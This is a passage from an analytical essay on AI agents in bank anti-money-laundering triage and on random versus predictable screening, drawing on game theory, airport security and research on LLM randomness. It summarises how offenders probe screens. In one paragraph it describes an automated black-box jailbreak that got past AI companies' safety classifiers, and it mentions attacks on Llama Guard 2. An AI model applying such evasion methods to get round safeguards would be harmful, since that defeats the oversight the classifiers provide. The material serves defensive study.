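| Cost of the extra misses | $1.8 million | $18 million |
| Expected number of blind spots discovered | 1 | 0.65 |
| Expected extra cost | $1.8 million | $11.7 million |

The shared blind spot costs about six and a half times as much, even though every agent is equally accurate at the start. The 0.65 is the chance that at least one of the ten groups succeeds, or 1 − 0.9¹⁰. The costs differ because offenders pass on what they learn. If each group kept its discovery to itself, the expected cost would be $1.8 million in both columns.

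The figures in the table are also based on offenders staying with their own bank. If they could all move to whichever bank had a known weakness, ten different blind spots would cost the banks as much as a shared one, though a rush of new customers might expose the offenders. With a shared model, however, a single repair by the supplier would protect all ten banks.

### Asking a model to be random

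A bank worried about predictability could tell its agent to send a random sample of the alerts it clears, say 5%, to a human, so that offenders can't count on any kind of case escaping human review. But language models are very bad at following such instructions.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, used a security patrol task to test whether models can choose at random. On each request, a model was told to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, and that an attacker was watching. If the choices were truly random, an attacker who hits one server would succeed 75% of the time, and no patrol strategy can lower that rate against a well-informed attacker. Gu and colleagues repeated the request 1,024 times for each of three Gemini models. An attacker who picked the least-inspected server would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against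 one model and 99.9% against the other two, which inspected that server about once in a thousand requests.

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) found the same weakness more widely in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*. They asked 11 models to draw numbers from 15 probability distributions, making 1,000 separate requests for each. Ten models failed the statistical test on every distribution. The simplest task, and the most relevant to triage, was a yes-or-no draw that should come out "yes" 70% of the time. Eight of the 11 models missed that share by about 30 percentage points, as a model would if it nearly always answered "yes". An agent with this habit, told to pick 5% of cleared alerts at random, might pick almost none.

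More capable models aren't reliably better at making random draws. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 448 tasks, and none produced a believable set of 100 draws more than 40% of the time. GPT-5.4 succeeded 15% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under 5%, while Qwen-3.5-2B, a far smaller model, reached 18%. Newer models may have improved, but a bank would have to test that on its own system.

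The usual adjustments don't eliminate the bias. Gu and colleagues raised the temperature to add randomness, but the draws remained biased, and very high settings produced garbled answers. Asking for many draws at once worked better for simple cases, but the results sometimes repeated every ten draws. The bias seems to come partly from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, since draws from the raw models they examined were much closer to even.

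When the researchers supplied a random number between 0 and 1, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters correctly converted it into an even choice among ten options. Having a model write its own code for the draw was less reliable. Gemini's code ran in an environment that apparently started from the same seed each time, and because the seed determines a generator's sequence, the code kept producing the same results. Telling models to set the seed from the clock helped, but not every model did so, and requests made at almost the same moment could still get similar numbers.

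A bank can avoid all this by making the random draw outside the model. After the agent clears an alert, ordinary software draws a number between 0 and 1 from a secure generator and sends the case to a human if the number is below 0.05. Every cleared case then has the same 5% chance of review, however confident the agent was in clearing it. A model choosing the cases itself could not guarantee this. The bank can log each draw for its auditors, and an offender who practises on a perfect copy of the agent still can't tell which of his cleared payments a human will see.

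## How does an offender learn what a screen lets through?

Most offenders don't have a copy of a bank's agent to study, so they have to work out what gets through from the bank's published rules, from how the bank handles their payments, and from other people.

### What a firm gives away

Offenders can learn most easily from published rules and reports. Anyone can look up the reporting threshold for cash, and the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, publishes reports on laundering methods. These sources show what generally attracts attention, but not how a particular agent will assess a cash business with good invoices.

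The outcome of a payment gives an offender more specific information, and a delay or a question can reveal even more. If a bank holds a transfer and asks for the contract behind it, the customer learns that the transfer looked odd and which document might get it released. Banks have to ask, because honest customers usually have an innocent explanation, but they can avoid revealing more than necessary. Torres and colleagues' agent lists the smallest changes that would have altered its decision, and an offender who obtained that list would have little need to experiment.

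Staff who leak information are another source. *Understanding the laundering of organized crime money* (Levi and Soudijn, 2020), a review of research on organised crime, points out that leaks do harm even when they are only suspected, because people who expect a client to hear about a report may not file it. Offenders can also compare firms before they open an account. The review describes an experiment in which researchers posed as dubious customers and emailed financial intermediaries around the world. Intermediaries in Britain, and especially the United States, applied the rules less strictly than those in notorious havens such as the British Virgin Islands.

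Finally, offenders learn from each other. A professional launderer, who moves money for several clients, sees results from many accounts, perhaps at several banks, while each client sees only those from his own.

An offender learns more from an outcome the sooner it arrives and the more closely it reflects the screen's decision. The usual pattern is roughly as follows, although firms differ.

| | First answer | What a pass shows | Usual cost of a failure |
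|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | Seconds to days | Little at first, since the bank may have reported it secretly | The account, and perhaps a police investigation |
| Card payment | Seconds | That the screen approved it, though the cardholder may dispute it later | One stolen card number |
| Social media post | Seconds to days | That the post is up, but not always how many people can see it | A post or an account |

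Card fraudsters find out fastest and most clearly whether an attempt worked, although a refusal often comes without a useful reason. Platforms often explain why they removed a post, as EU law requires, and these explanations make it easier for users to switch to coded language.

Banks give offenders the least clear feedback, partly for legal reasons. In most countries a bank commits an offence if it tips off a customer about a suspicious activity report, and it may let the payment go through after filing one. A successful payment can therefore mean that the agent cleared it or that an investigator is building a case. This ambiguity fades if nothing else happens. Levi and Soudijn cite a 2017 estimate by Europol, the EU's police agency, that only 10% of reports lead to further investigation. They think this figure understates the reports' value, but an offender whose account is still open a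 year later will conclude, correctly for his purposes, that his method works.

Closing an account is a much clearer signal. When Levi and Soudijn were writing, the British building society Nationwide had 15 million customers and was closing about 12,000 accounts a year, half of them as suspected mule accounts. Someone learned from each closure that the account had attracted attention.

Offenders can find a gap without any such signal. Commonwealth Bank of Australia failed to connect 53,750 large cash deposits made through its machines to its money-laundering controls. According to Levi and Soudijn, large numbers of organised criminals exploited this. How they found the gap is unclear, but anyone who kept depositing cash and never heard from the bank had good reason to continue.

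### How many passes are enough?

If an agent either always clears a certain pattern of payment or always stops it, an offender can find out which with a single payment.

An offender takes longer to learn what a screen lets through if some patterns pass only half the time, as they might with a team of analysts who disagree. Suppose he starts out thinking it equally likely that his pattern always passes and that it passes half the time. The chance of three passes in a row is 1 if it always passes and 1/8 if it passes half the time. After three passes in a row, he should be 1/(1 + 1/8), or 89%, sure that it always passes. After five, he should be 97% sure.

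How sure he becomes also depends on what he believed before the test. If he thought that only one such pattern in ten was reliable, three passes would make him 47% sure that this one is, and five would make him 78% sure. The experiment is risky, because a pattern that passes half the time has a 7 in 8 chance of failing at least once in three attempts.

A bank can create the same uncertainty with a consistent agent. If the agent escalates every payment of a certain pattern, but the bank lets half of them through while it investigates, the offender sees the same results as if the agent had cleared half of them. He learns the difference only when the bank acts on its suspicions, so a slow investigation can be useful as long as it eventually leads to action.

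Small random checks are harder to detect. Suppose a pattern either always passes or passes only 95% of the time, because a human reviews and stops a random 5%. The offender would need 41 passes in a row to be 89% sure that it always passes. The difference matters if he has a hundred payments to make, since at a 95% pass rate he has less than a 1% chance of getting them all through.

### The airport argument

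A debate about airport security in the 2000s concerned whether this kind of testing helps an attacker. In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced a computer system, CAPS, that scored passengers and selected the riskiest for extra checks. In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued that this was less secure than choosing passengers at random.

Their argument relied on passengers noticing when they are searched. A terrorist group could send its members on ordinary flights, unarmed, see which of them were not searched, and choose one of those for the attack. Suppose an airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers. If it chooses them at random, every attacker faces an 8% chance of a search. If it instead searches the 6% with the highest scores and a random 2%, a member who reliably scores too low to be in that 6% faces only a 2% chance.

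The effect on the chance of being caught is much smaller. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that an extra search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and that the ordinary screening everyone goes through catches 25%. On those figures, random selection catches 29% of attackers, and profiling catches 26% of those who have tested it thoroughly. The difference is small because few passengers get an extra search under either system, so ordinary screening accounts for most of the attackers caught.

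In simulations of 7,000 attacks for each combination of settings, profiling did worse than random selection once a terrorist group required four test flights without a search before each attack. This held even when the profile separated terrorists from other passengers quite well, because the group needed only one member whom the profile did not flag.

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that testing can also deter attackers. They imagined a lone attacker whom the profile has a 60% chance of selecting for an extra search, and they left out random searches for simplicity. Ordinary screening would stop him 20% of the time and an extra search 85% of the time. He will attack only if he thinks his chance of success is at least 25%.

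If the offender doesn't test the system, his chance of success is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80%, or 41%, so he attacks. If he tests it, he has a 60% chance of being searched. If he is searched, he knows that an attack would succeed only 15% of the time, and gives up. Otherwise he attacks with an 80% chance of success. Overall, he succeeds 0.4 × 80%, or 32%, of the time. Testing lowers his chance of success by nine percentage points because he abandons attacks that would sometimes have worked despite the search.

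This reply depends heavily on the attacker being alone. With the same numbers, a group of two members with unrelated scores has a 64% chance of having at least one whom the profile doesn't select. If the group tests both, it succeeds 51% of the time, compared with 41% without testing. Martonosi and Barnett are right that similar examples exist for groups, but the conditions are narrow. For this group, testing would backfire only if the profile had between about an 81% and an 85% chance of selecting each member.

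They also doubted that a terrorist group could keep supplying members with unrelated scores, since intelligence services may know who associates with whom. This is a good objection to Chakrabarti and Strauss, whose argument depends on a large and varied group, a profile that stays the same between the test and the attack, and tests that carry no risk of arrest.

Most of these conditions fit organised money laundering better than they fit terrorism. An organiser with 200 mule accounts has far more testers than a terrorist cell, and the bank's agent may stay the same for months. If a test fails, he will usually lose an account rather than his freedom. He also gains more from what he learns, because he can reuse a working method, whereas a suicide attacker uses it once. The condition that the accounts are unrelated fits least well. A bank that connects them, as the Hong Kong bank did when it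 spotted the same furniture behind different faces, can shut down the whole network after one failed test.

Whether failed tests make a launderer give up depends on how much he loses each time. Suppose that each failed test costs an organiser a $500 mule account, and that a method that works would earn him $50,000. He would roughly break even if one method in a hundred worked, so a few failures shouldn't discourage him much. These figures are invented, but 1% is so far below the 25% in Martonosi and Barnett's example that the conclusion would probably hold with more realistic ones. Their argument is more convincing for a café owner who launders money through his own business account. He has only one account, in his own name, and a single awkward question from the bank might make him stop.

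Both papers support improving the screening that everyone gets. In Chakrabarti and Strauss's model, raising the catch rate of ordinary screening from 25% to 40% lifts the share of attackers caught under random selection from 29% to 43%. Martonosi and Barnett found that a small improvement in ordinary screening usually helps more than an equal improvement in the profile or in the extra searches. In a bank, ordinary screening is the software that checks every payment or customer before triage. It was the weaker stage in Huyut's sanctions test, so improving it may well be a better investment than improving the agent.

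### Learning a classifier by asking it

A launderer can change the payment as well as the person who sends it. Computer scientists have studied how many attempts it takes to find a version that gets past a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered an attacker who can submit any case and sees only whether it passes. He wants the passing version closest to the one he would ideally send. A spammer, for instance, wants to change as few words of his pitch as possible. Lowd and Meek studied simple filters that give each word a weight and block a message if the total is too high. They proved that an attacker can always find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes, and that the number of attempts he needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, which computer scientists regard as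 manageable.

They also proved that determining whether a particular word affects such a filter can be intractable. Getting past a filter can therefore be much easier than understanding it, although the proofs cover only this simple type of filter.

Lowd and Meek tested the method by training two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and attacking them 1,000 times with each of three word lists. Depending on the filter and the list, the median attack needed between about 9,000 and 261,000 test messages. Over half of the attacks came within 17% of the minimum number of changes. These figures exclude attempts in which the attacker never found a usable starting point, which made up 16% of attempts on one filter and 28% on the other.

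Test payments are slower and riskier to make than test emails. An organiser with 200 accounts, each making one test payment a day, would need 45 days to make 9,000 of them, and the bank would probably notice. But a launderer may need fewer attempts, because Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse rather than quick, and they say that knowledge of the field can reduce the number significantly. A launderer may also settle for any method that moves the money at a tolerable cost, rather than look for the best one.

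An offender may not need to choose his tests. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a rule for telling good cases from bad, an attacker who sees enough of the rule's decisions can efficiently learn to copy it, so a better learning method for the defender also helps the attacker.

If a defender switches at random between two classifiers, an attacker can't copy the screen perfectly. If the two disagree on 10% of cases and each is used half the time, the attacker's best copy will be wrong 5% of the time. But two accurate classifiers rarely disagree, so the copy will still be right in most cases. When Vorobeychik and Li tested this on emails from the energy company Enron, the advantage of switching faded as the defender trained both classifiers on more data.

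The theorem assumes that the attacker sees decisions on a representative sample of cases. A launderer sees decisions only on his own payments and those his associates tell him about. He will learn the rule well for the kinds of payment he and his associates make, which may be all he needs, but hardly at all for others.

Recent work on language models suggests that the problem remains. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) tested the classifiers that AI companies use to block dangerous requests to their chatbots. Some of these had withstood thousands of hours of attack by human testers. An automated search got past Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers using only whether each attempt was flagged. A launderer gets much the same information when a payment passes or fails, although more slowly and less reliably.

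The search also set off many flags before it succeeded. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend that companies monitor attempts in batches as well as one at a time. This should work better for a bank than for a chatbot, because the offender can lose an account with every flag. But the bank has to notice that the alerts belong together, which is hard if they come from 200 accounts in different names and different analysts clear or escalate them one by one.

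An attack on one model may not work on another. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports that researchers with full access to Llama Guard 2, a moderation model from Meta, got past it on 80% of 2,000 examples. Attacks developed on two older and much smaller language models almost never worked on it. This suggests that a launderer who practises at home needs the same model that the screen uses. But the older models differ from Llama Guard 2 far more than two current chatbots differ from each other. The attacks also relied on fine adjustments to the models' inputs, which are more likely to be specific to one model than a general habit, such as trusting invoices, would be.

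### Do launderers bother to learn?

All this assumes that offenders experiment and draw sensible conclusions, but much of the evidence describes people who do neither. According to Levi and Soudijn, most organised criminals spend much of their cash on high living, pretend that a relative lent them money, or mix illicit cash with the takings of a real business. Only a few set up complex schemes with offshore companies. Researchers who interviewed 222 drug offenders in British prisons found that most had used unsophisticated methods. *Financial Risk Management Strategies of Illicit SMEs* (Berry and Gundur, 2024) likewise describes small and mid-level drug dealers who typically launder their own money by simple means.

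Many offenders don't look very hard for the best place to put their money either. A Dutch study of 1,196 investments by convicted organised criminals, which Levi and Soudijn discuss, found that they mostly bought property and businesses close to home or in their country of origin. Nazzari and Riccardi (2024), in *Cleaning mafia cash*, also conclude that launderers often don't behave like profit-maximising firms. An offender who buys a local business because he knows the owner is unlikely to run controlled experiments to learn what his bank flags.

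But researchers mostly study people who were caught. The interviewers in the British prisons noted that dealers with better methods may have been less willing to volunteer, and such dealers may also be less likely to end up in prison. Riccardi and Reuter (2024), in *The Varieties of Money Laundering and the Determinants of Offender Choices*, likewise suggest that criminal cases may look routine because the police miss the sophisticated ones. Nazzari (2024), in *Lost in the Maze*, also found that some types of offender in Italy use a broader range of methods than others.

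Criminals' use of simple methods may also reflect the controls they face more than their abilities. Levi and Soudijn argue that laundering needs to be only as complex as the controls force it to be. A launderer who can satisfy a jeweller with a story about a birthday present doesn't need a shell company. Launderers learned little while controls were weak, but that is only modest evidence that they would learn little from a better screen.

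The few who learn can also sell what they know to other offenders. Estimates of how many criminals use professional launderers vary widely. One Dutch study found them in 2 of 52 money-laundering convictions, while another found them in about half of 31 investigations into large-scale cocaine smuggling. Levi and Soudijn say the second figure is higher partly because investigators looked for professionals from the start. They suspect the true share is closer to 100% for crimes with very large profits.

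If the clients of professional launderers were the only ones who copied the invoices in the earlier example, there would be between 7 extra misses and the original 90, based on the two Dutch studies. The lower figure is probably more realistic for a bank whose illicit customers are mostly small-time dealers. But the clients of professionals have more money to move, so even a few of them could account for much of the harm.

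Offenders could also become concentrated in a blind spot without learning anything. Chakrabarti and Strauss compared terrorist groups to the peppered moths of industrial England, which became darker as birds ate the pale ones that stood out against the soot. A bank similarly selects among launderers when it closes the accounts it catches and leaves the others open.

Suppose 200 launderers are active at a bank, and each makes one payment a month that raises an alert. The agent always misses the 10% who attach a plausible invoice and always catches everyone else. The bank closes the accounts of those caught, and new launderers replace them, one in ten of whom also use invoices. The agent misses 20 payments in the first month, 38 in the second and about 94 in the sixth. An agent that missed a random 10% each month would still miss only about 20 in the sixth month, because a launderer who was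 lucky one month would probably be caught the next.

In reality, police investigations and tips from other banks would remove some of the survivors and slow this down, and any deliberate copying would speed it up. Without these influences, the bank's confirmed cases would fall from 180 in the first month to about 106 in the sixth, even though it had just as many launderers as before.

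## In theory, when does a predictable screen lose to a randomised one?

In game theory, a Stackelberg security game is a standard model of a defender whose opponent can study the defences before acting. The defender commits to a policy, such as "review every cash deposit" or "review a random third of them". The offender observes the policy and picks his best response, which may be to stay away. If the policy is random, he knows the odds but not whether his own case will be reviewed. The defender looks for the policy that works best after the offender has responded to it.

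Going first can help the defender. In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues give an example in which the leader scores 2 if both players choose at the same time. If the leader commits in advance to an option that would normally be a mistake, the follower's best response changes and the leader scores 3. Committing to a coin toss between the two options raises the score to 3.5. This works only if the follower knows about the commitment, so random checks can't deter offenders who don't know about them, though they may still catch some.

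### Two types of alert, 100 reviews

Suppose a bank has 100 alerts of type A, 100 of type B, and enough staff for 100 reviews. An offender can make his payment look like either type. He gains 10 from an unreviewed A and 6 from an unreviewed B, and he loses 10 if a reviewer opens his case. Each policy in the table uses 100 reviews.

| Alerts reviewed | Offender's average result with A | Offender's average result with B | His best response |
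|---|---|---|---|
| All of A, none of B | −10 | +6 | Use B |
| A random 80% of A and 20% of B | −6 | +2.8 | Use B |
| A random 5/9 of A and 4/9 of B | −1.1 | −1.1 | Stay out |

If the bank reviews all the A alerts because more money is at stake in them, an informed offender uses B and gains 6 every time. Under the last policy, he expects to lose about 1.1 whether he uses A or B, so he stays out. The middle row shows that randomising deters him only if the odds are about right.

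The offender can no longer expect to profit once the chance of review reaches the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. That threshold is 10/20 for type A and 6/16 for type B, so the bank could deter him with 50 random reviews of A and 38 of B, or 88 in total. A fixed rule would have to cover all 200 alerts, because he would offend wherever it left alerts unreviewed.

But all of this depends on the offender knowing the rule. One who doesn't, and simply goes for the larger prize, will use type A. The fixed rule catches him every time, while the randomised one catches him only five times in nine. If 100 offenders try their luck, the fixed rule misses all the informed ones and the randomised rule misses 4/9 of the uninformed ones. The fixed rule therefore misses fewer people as long as no more than about 30 of the 100 know how it works. (The bank can lower this number slightly by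 reviewing 62 of A and 38 of B, which still keeps informed offenders out.)

Many launderers don't seem to experiment, so a bank whose illicit customers are mostly small-time dealers could reasonably prefer the fixed rule. I doubt that rule would stay the better choice for long, because it removes the offenders who use A and leaves those who use B.

### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

The best-known use of such a model is at Los Angeles International Airport, where police can't watch every road and terminal at once. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) describes how police used to run one vehicle checkpoint a day, keep it in place all day, and rotate it through the possible sites in a fixed order. Anyone who watched for a few weeks could work out where it would be next.

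In August 2007 the police started using a program called ARMOR to schedule the checkpoints, and in November they extended it to patrols with dogs. The police give it estimates of how much damage an attack by each road would do, how likely a checkpoint is to catch the attacker given the traffic there, and what different kinds of attacker want. ARMOR calculates the best odds for each combination of sites, then draws a schedule at random using those odds. Pita and colleagues illustrate this with two checkpoints and three roads, one much less important than the others. The program might put one checkpoint on each of the two important roads 70% of the time and use each of the other two pairs of roads 15% of the time.

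Officers can override the schedule, but the program warns them when a change would undo too much of the randomness. The draw also removed some of the officers' habits. Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* reports that ARMOR also decided the order in which officers inspected cars, which took away much of their discretion. Airport employees, who weren't used to searches, then faced them more often.

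Schneier (2007), in *Randomness at Airport Security*, called the program a great idea, and it probably was an improvement on a repeating sequence. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because most of the measurements come from the model itself. In one comparison, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule scored higher than six teams that chose terminals with equal odds. The score uses the police's own estimates and assumes an attacker who responds perfectly. If those assumptions hold, the comparison is good evidence that weighted odds beat equal odds, but it doesn't test them. Taylor and colleagues did find that quadrupling the harm from successful attacks barely changed the checkpoint schedules, and that ARMOR's schedules also did better against paid volunteers in a laboratory game.

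The results from the airport are much weaker evidence. By January 2008 the police had found three firearms and three cars with drugs, according to Route Fifty, and in January 2009 alone they found firearms in seven stops. But a larger budget had allowed the police to run several checkpoints at a time instead of one, which should lead to more finds under any schedule. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment. The drivers who were caught had presumably not studied the checkpoints, so catching them is weak evidence that the schedule was hard to learn.

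Nobody measured whether ARMOR deterred attackers. Taylor and colleagues explain that this would require counting attacks that did not happen, and that switching the system on and off to compare days would be impractical and possibly unethical. A bank could test deterrence more easily because it has thousands of alerts a month rather than a handful of plots in a decade. It could add random reviews in half its branches and compare them with the rest.

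### Offenders who can afford to lose

In *Fighting Terror with Uncertainty*, the computer scientist Matt Blaze objected to another kind of random screening. After a passenger tried to blow up a flight to Detroit on Christmas Day, the US Transportation Security Administration said it relied on giving passengers different checks at unpredictable times. Blaze agreed that spot checks deter tax cheats and fare dodgers, who fear punishment. But he argued that a terrorist group with enough volunteers doesn't mind losing some of them. It can equip them all for the weakest check they might face and send several, knowing that some will probably get through.

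Blaze thinks even a successful search could serve the group's purposes. If a random check finds a bomb, the authorities have to worry about the passengers who didn't get that check and may have to ground every flight.

The part about grounding flights doesn't apply to money laundering, since a launderer gains nothing when a bank catches him, but the part about expendable members fits an organiser with 200 mule accounts rather well. Suppose a reviewed offender in the two-type example loses 1 instead of 10, because he forfeits only an account that belongs to somebody else. To deter him, the bank would have to review 91% of the A alerts and 86% of the B alerts, or about 177 of the 200. If it has only 100 reviews, its best option is to review about 61 A alerts and 39 B alerts, which leaves him an average gain of 3.3 per attempt. He still offends, but he gains little more than half of the 6 he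 would gain under the fixed rule.

A bank that sends a random 5% of cleared alerts to a human would deter only people who stand to lose at least 19 times what they would gain. That could include a café owner who risks prison for a few thousand dollars, but probably not the organiser. Random reviews would have to be justified against him mainly by what they catch and what the bank learns from each catch about his other accounts.

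Blaze's alternative was to work out what someone would need to bring down an aircraft and build checks that reliably find it on every passenger. He compares this to a safe that resists burglars for 15 minutes, which is good enough if an alarm brings the police within 14. It would be much harder to plan security around a safe that resisted them for a random length of time. Random triage would create the same problem for a bank, because its investigators need to know what triage will and won't pass on to them. A bank can avoid most of this problem by adding random reviews on top of a dependable minimum.

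### Games about alert queues

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2017) presents a model much closer to triage. A defender receives several types of alert, each with a random number of false alarms, and has a limited budget for investigating them. The defender ranks the types by priority and works down the list until the budget runs out. An attacker chooses among several attacks, each of which triggers certain types of alert with known probabilities. The defender catches the attacker by investigating any alert that the attack raised.

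If the defender always checks alerts in the same order, the attacker picks an attack that sets off only alerts near the bottom of the list. The defender can prevent this by choosing at random among several orders, with odds that take into account how the attacker will respond. Laszka and colleagues assume that the attacker knows these odds, following an old principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works.

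They proved that finding the best odds is NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases quickly. Their shortcut builds a small set of useful lists, adding one at a time. With seven types of alert, it came close to the best possible result in under 17 seconds on average, compared with more than nine minutes for the exact method.

They also tried the shortcut on five days of access logs from a hospital's medical records, where the concern is staff who look up patients they have no reason to see. The logs contained about 8.5 million accesses and 864,000 alerts, but they used only three departments and 12 patients so they could still calculate the exact answer. This tested the shortcut's arithmetic, not how much a random order gains over a fixed one or how real snoopers behave. In *Get Your Workload in Order*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) later added a cap on the effort spent on each type,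 and report that their randomised policies did significantly better than policies designed without game theory.

A bank's queue also changes from hour to hour, and a clever offender would wait until it was full. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, allowed for this by letting the attacker see the whole queue and every past review. Their method starts with a few simple policies for each side and finds the best mixture of them. One learning program then searches for the best attack against the defender's mixture, while another searches for the best defence against the attacker's. The method adds both to the existing policies and repeats until neither side can improve much, which took fewer than 15 rounds.

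One test used a public set of nearly 285,000 card transactions, of which fewer than 0.2% were fraudulent. Excluding the kinds of fraud that were easy to catch left three kinds of attack and three types of alert. There were about 96 false alerts in each half-hour, and the defender could typically review 10 to 30 alerts. Against an attacker who played as well as possible, the defender usually lost at least 25% less than with any of three rival methods.

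The 25% is the gain over an even split of the budget and two earlier game-theoretic methods. None of these was a simple fixed list, so the figure doesn't measure the benefit of replacing a predictable screen. The paper's other test, on attacks against a computer network, is more relevant. The defender there did worst by following the fixed priorities built into the detection software. Spreading the reviews evenly did much better, and the learned policy cut losses by about half compared with an even spread. Part of this last gain came from reacting to the state of the queue rather than from randomising.

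A method designed for a clever opponent can do worse against a simpler one. In the fraud test, when the attacker went for the most valuable frauds he could afford, one of the earlier methods beat the new one by 8% to 13%. In the two-type example, the fixed rule also did better against offenders who went straight for the larger prize. But a clever attacker in the fraud test could have raised that earlier method's losses by nearly 18%.

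All the attackers in these studies were programs. The fraudsters in the card data had made their choices before the policy existed, so the results show what an ideal learner could do rather than what real fraudsters do. More recent work also uses simulated attackers. *SAC-AP* (2022) applies a newer learning method to alert queues. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) concerns which software flaws to fix on a limited budget, and its simulated attacker records which tactics have worked and tries new routes after a failure.

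### Cheap forgeries and a tempting shortcut

In the alert games, the offender chooses which crime to commit. An offender can also commit the same crime with paperwork that looks less suspicious. Research on strategic classification covers cases like this, where people can spend money or effort to change how they look to a classifier without changing what they are.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example that can be adapted to invoices. Suppose half of a bank's flagged customers are honest and have a genuine invoice, and the other half are launderers who don't. A forged invoice costs a launderer half of what getting cleared is worth to him. If the bank clears only customers with an invoice, all the launderers buy forgeries. The bank then clears everyone and is right half the time, and no other fixed rule does better.

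Now suppose the bank clears everyone with an invoice and a random half of those without one. A forged invoice would raise a launderer's chance of being cleared from 50% to 100%. That gain is worth exactly what the forgery costs, so he has no reason to buy one. The bank clears all the honest customers and half the launderers, and it is right 75% of the time.

The arithmetic depends only on the difference between the chances of escalation with and without an invoice, so a bank need not clear obviously suspicious cases on a coin toss, which no compliance officer would want to defend. It could instead escalate everyone without an invoice and a random half of those with one. It would still be right 75% of the time, but its errors would be needless escalations rather than misses, which are more serious.

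The benefit shrinks as forgeries get cheaper. If a forged invoice cost only 5% of what getting cleared is worth, the bank would have to escalate 95% of the customers who had an invoice, and it would be right only 52.5% of the time. Forged invoices are probably cheap compared with the sums that organised launderers move. A bank might therefore gain more from checks that are expensive to defeat than from adjusting the odds of escalation. For example, it could confirm an invoice with the company that supposedly issued it.

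Braverman and Garg also found that a successful random policy gives the screener a reason to abandon it. Once nobody forges invoices, an invoice is perfect evidence of honesty, and the bank could be right every time by trusting it, but then the forgeries would come back. They proved that, in their model, any randomised classifier that beats the best fixed one has this problem. I think a bank manager who sees that random reviews of well-documented cases hardly ever find anything will want to cut them, although they may find so little because they deter forgery.

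The temptation is greater when there are many institutions. A bank that discourages forgery pays for all of its extra reviews, while every other bank shares the benefit. Braverman and Garg suggest making the information noisy, because it is easier to commit to not seeing something than to ignore it after seeing it. In one of their examples, a fixed rule using noisy information is more accurate than any fixed rule using exact information. A bank could do something similar by showing its agent a random selection of a customer's documents. A launderer then couldn't tell which forgeries the agent would see, but the agent would also miss some real evidence.

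Their results cover only cases that differ along a single scale. Geary and Gouk (2025) removed this limit in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*. A randomised screen can always give all its weight to the best fixed rule, so the best randomised screen is never less accurate than the best fixed one. They proved that it is more accurate if the best fixed rule still makes mistakes after people have gamed it and there are at least two equally good rules that nobody can game with the same change.

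A bank could try to meet the second condition by picking one of several AI models at random for each file, but this would gain it little if the same changes to a name and date got past all of them. In Huyut's sanctions test, DeepSeek's model failed mostly on slightly wrong dates and Gemma mostly on reordered or mistyped names. A listed person could use a slightly wrong date and a reordered name together, which might get past both models.

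*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) considers a screen that learns from its mistakes round by round. When some available rule is always right, randomness can significantly lower the limit on mistakes that the best method can guarantee if people game the screen, but not if nobody does.

### When a known rule works better

Random checks spread the threat of being caught over many cases, and that threat can become too weak to deter anyone. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses speeding drivers to explain why an announced rule is sometimes better. Suppose police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, speeding is worth $20 a mile to a driver, and the fine is $100. (The numbers are mine.) If the police hide, the expected fine is $10 a mile and everyone speeds everywhere. If they announce where they are, drivers slow down for those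 10 miles. With a fine of $300, the expected fine from hidden police would be $30 a mile and drivers would keep to the limit on all 100 miles, so hiding would be much better.

Lazear's main subject is school tests, where the conclusion is similar. Students who find learning hard need to know exactly what the test will cover, because the mere possibility of being tested on anything won't get them to study.

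*A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional bursts of intense checking. These crackdowns combine predictable and random checking, because nobody knows when the next one will come, but while it lasts the chance of getting caught is high enough to deter offenders. A bank with too few investigators to review 5% of everything could assign them all to one type of payment for a month and announce it.

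The speeding example holds only if drivers who slow down for the police don't compensate by driving faster elsewhere. Launderers often do compensate, for example by splitting cash deposits to stay under the reporting threshold. In the two-type example, announcing that the bank reviews all A alerts just sends the offender to B. Announced checks are therefore most useful where the offender has no good alternatives, or only expensive ones.

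Predictability also does no harm if a check covers everyone and works. A person on a sanctions list gains nothing from knowing that the bank compares every customer's name with the list, if the comparison finds his name however he spells it. The name-matching software in Huyut's test did not meet that condition.

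## Do people exploit predictable enforcement in field experiments?

In theory, random checks work better than fixed ones mainly against offenders who learn how enforcement works, and many launderers seem to learn little. The best evidence on how quickly people learn comes from studies of fish stalls, roads and phones rather than banks.

### Illegal hake in Chile

Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. The national fisheries service, Sernapesca, struggles to enforce the ban at sea because small boats work at night from hundreds of scattered villages, so it inspects street markets instead. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) tested different ways of scheduling these inspections during the 2015 ban.

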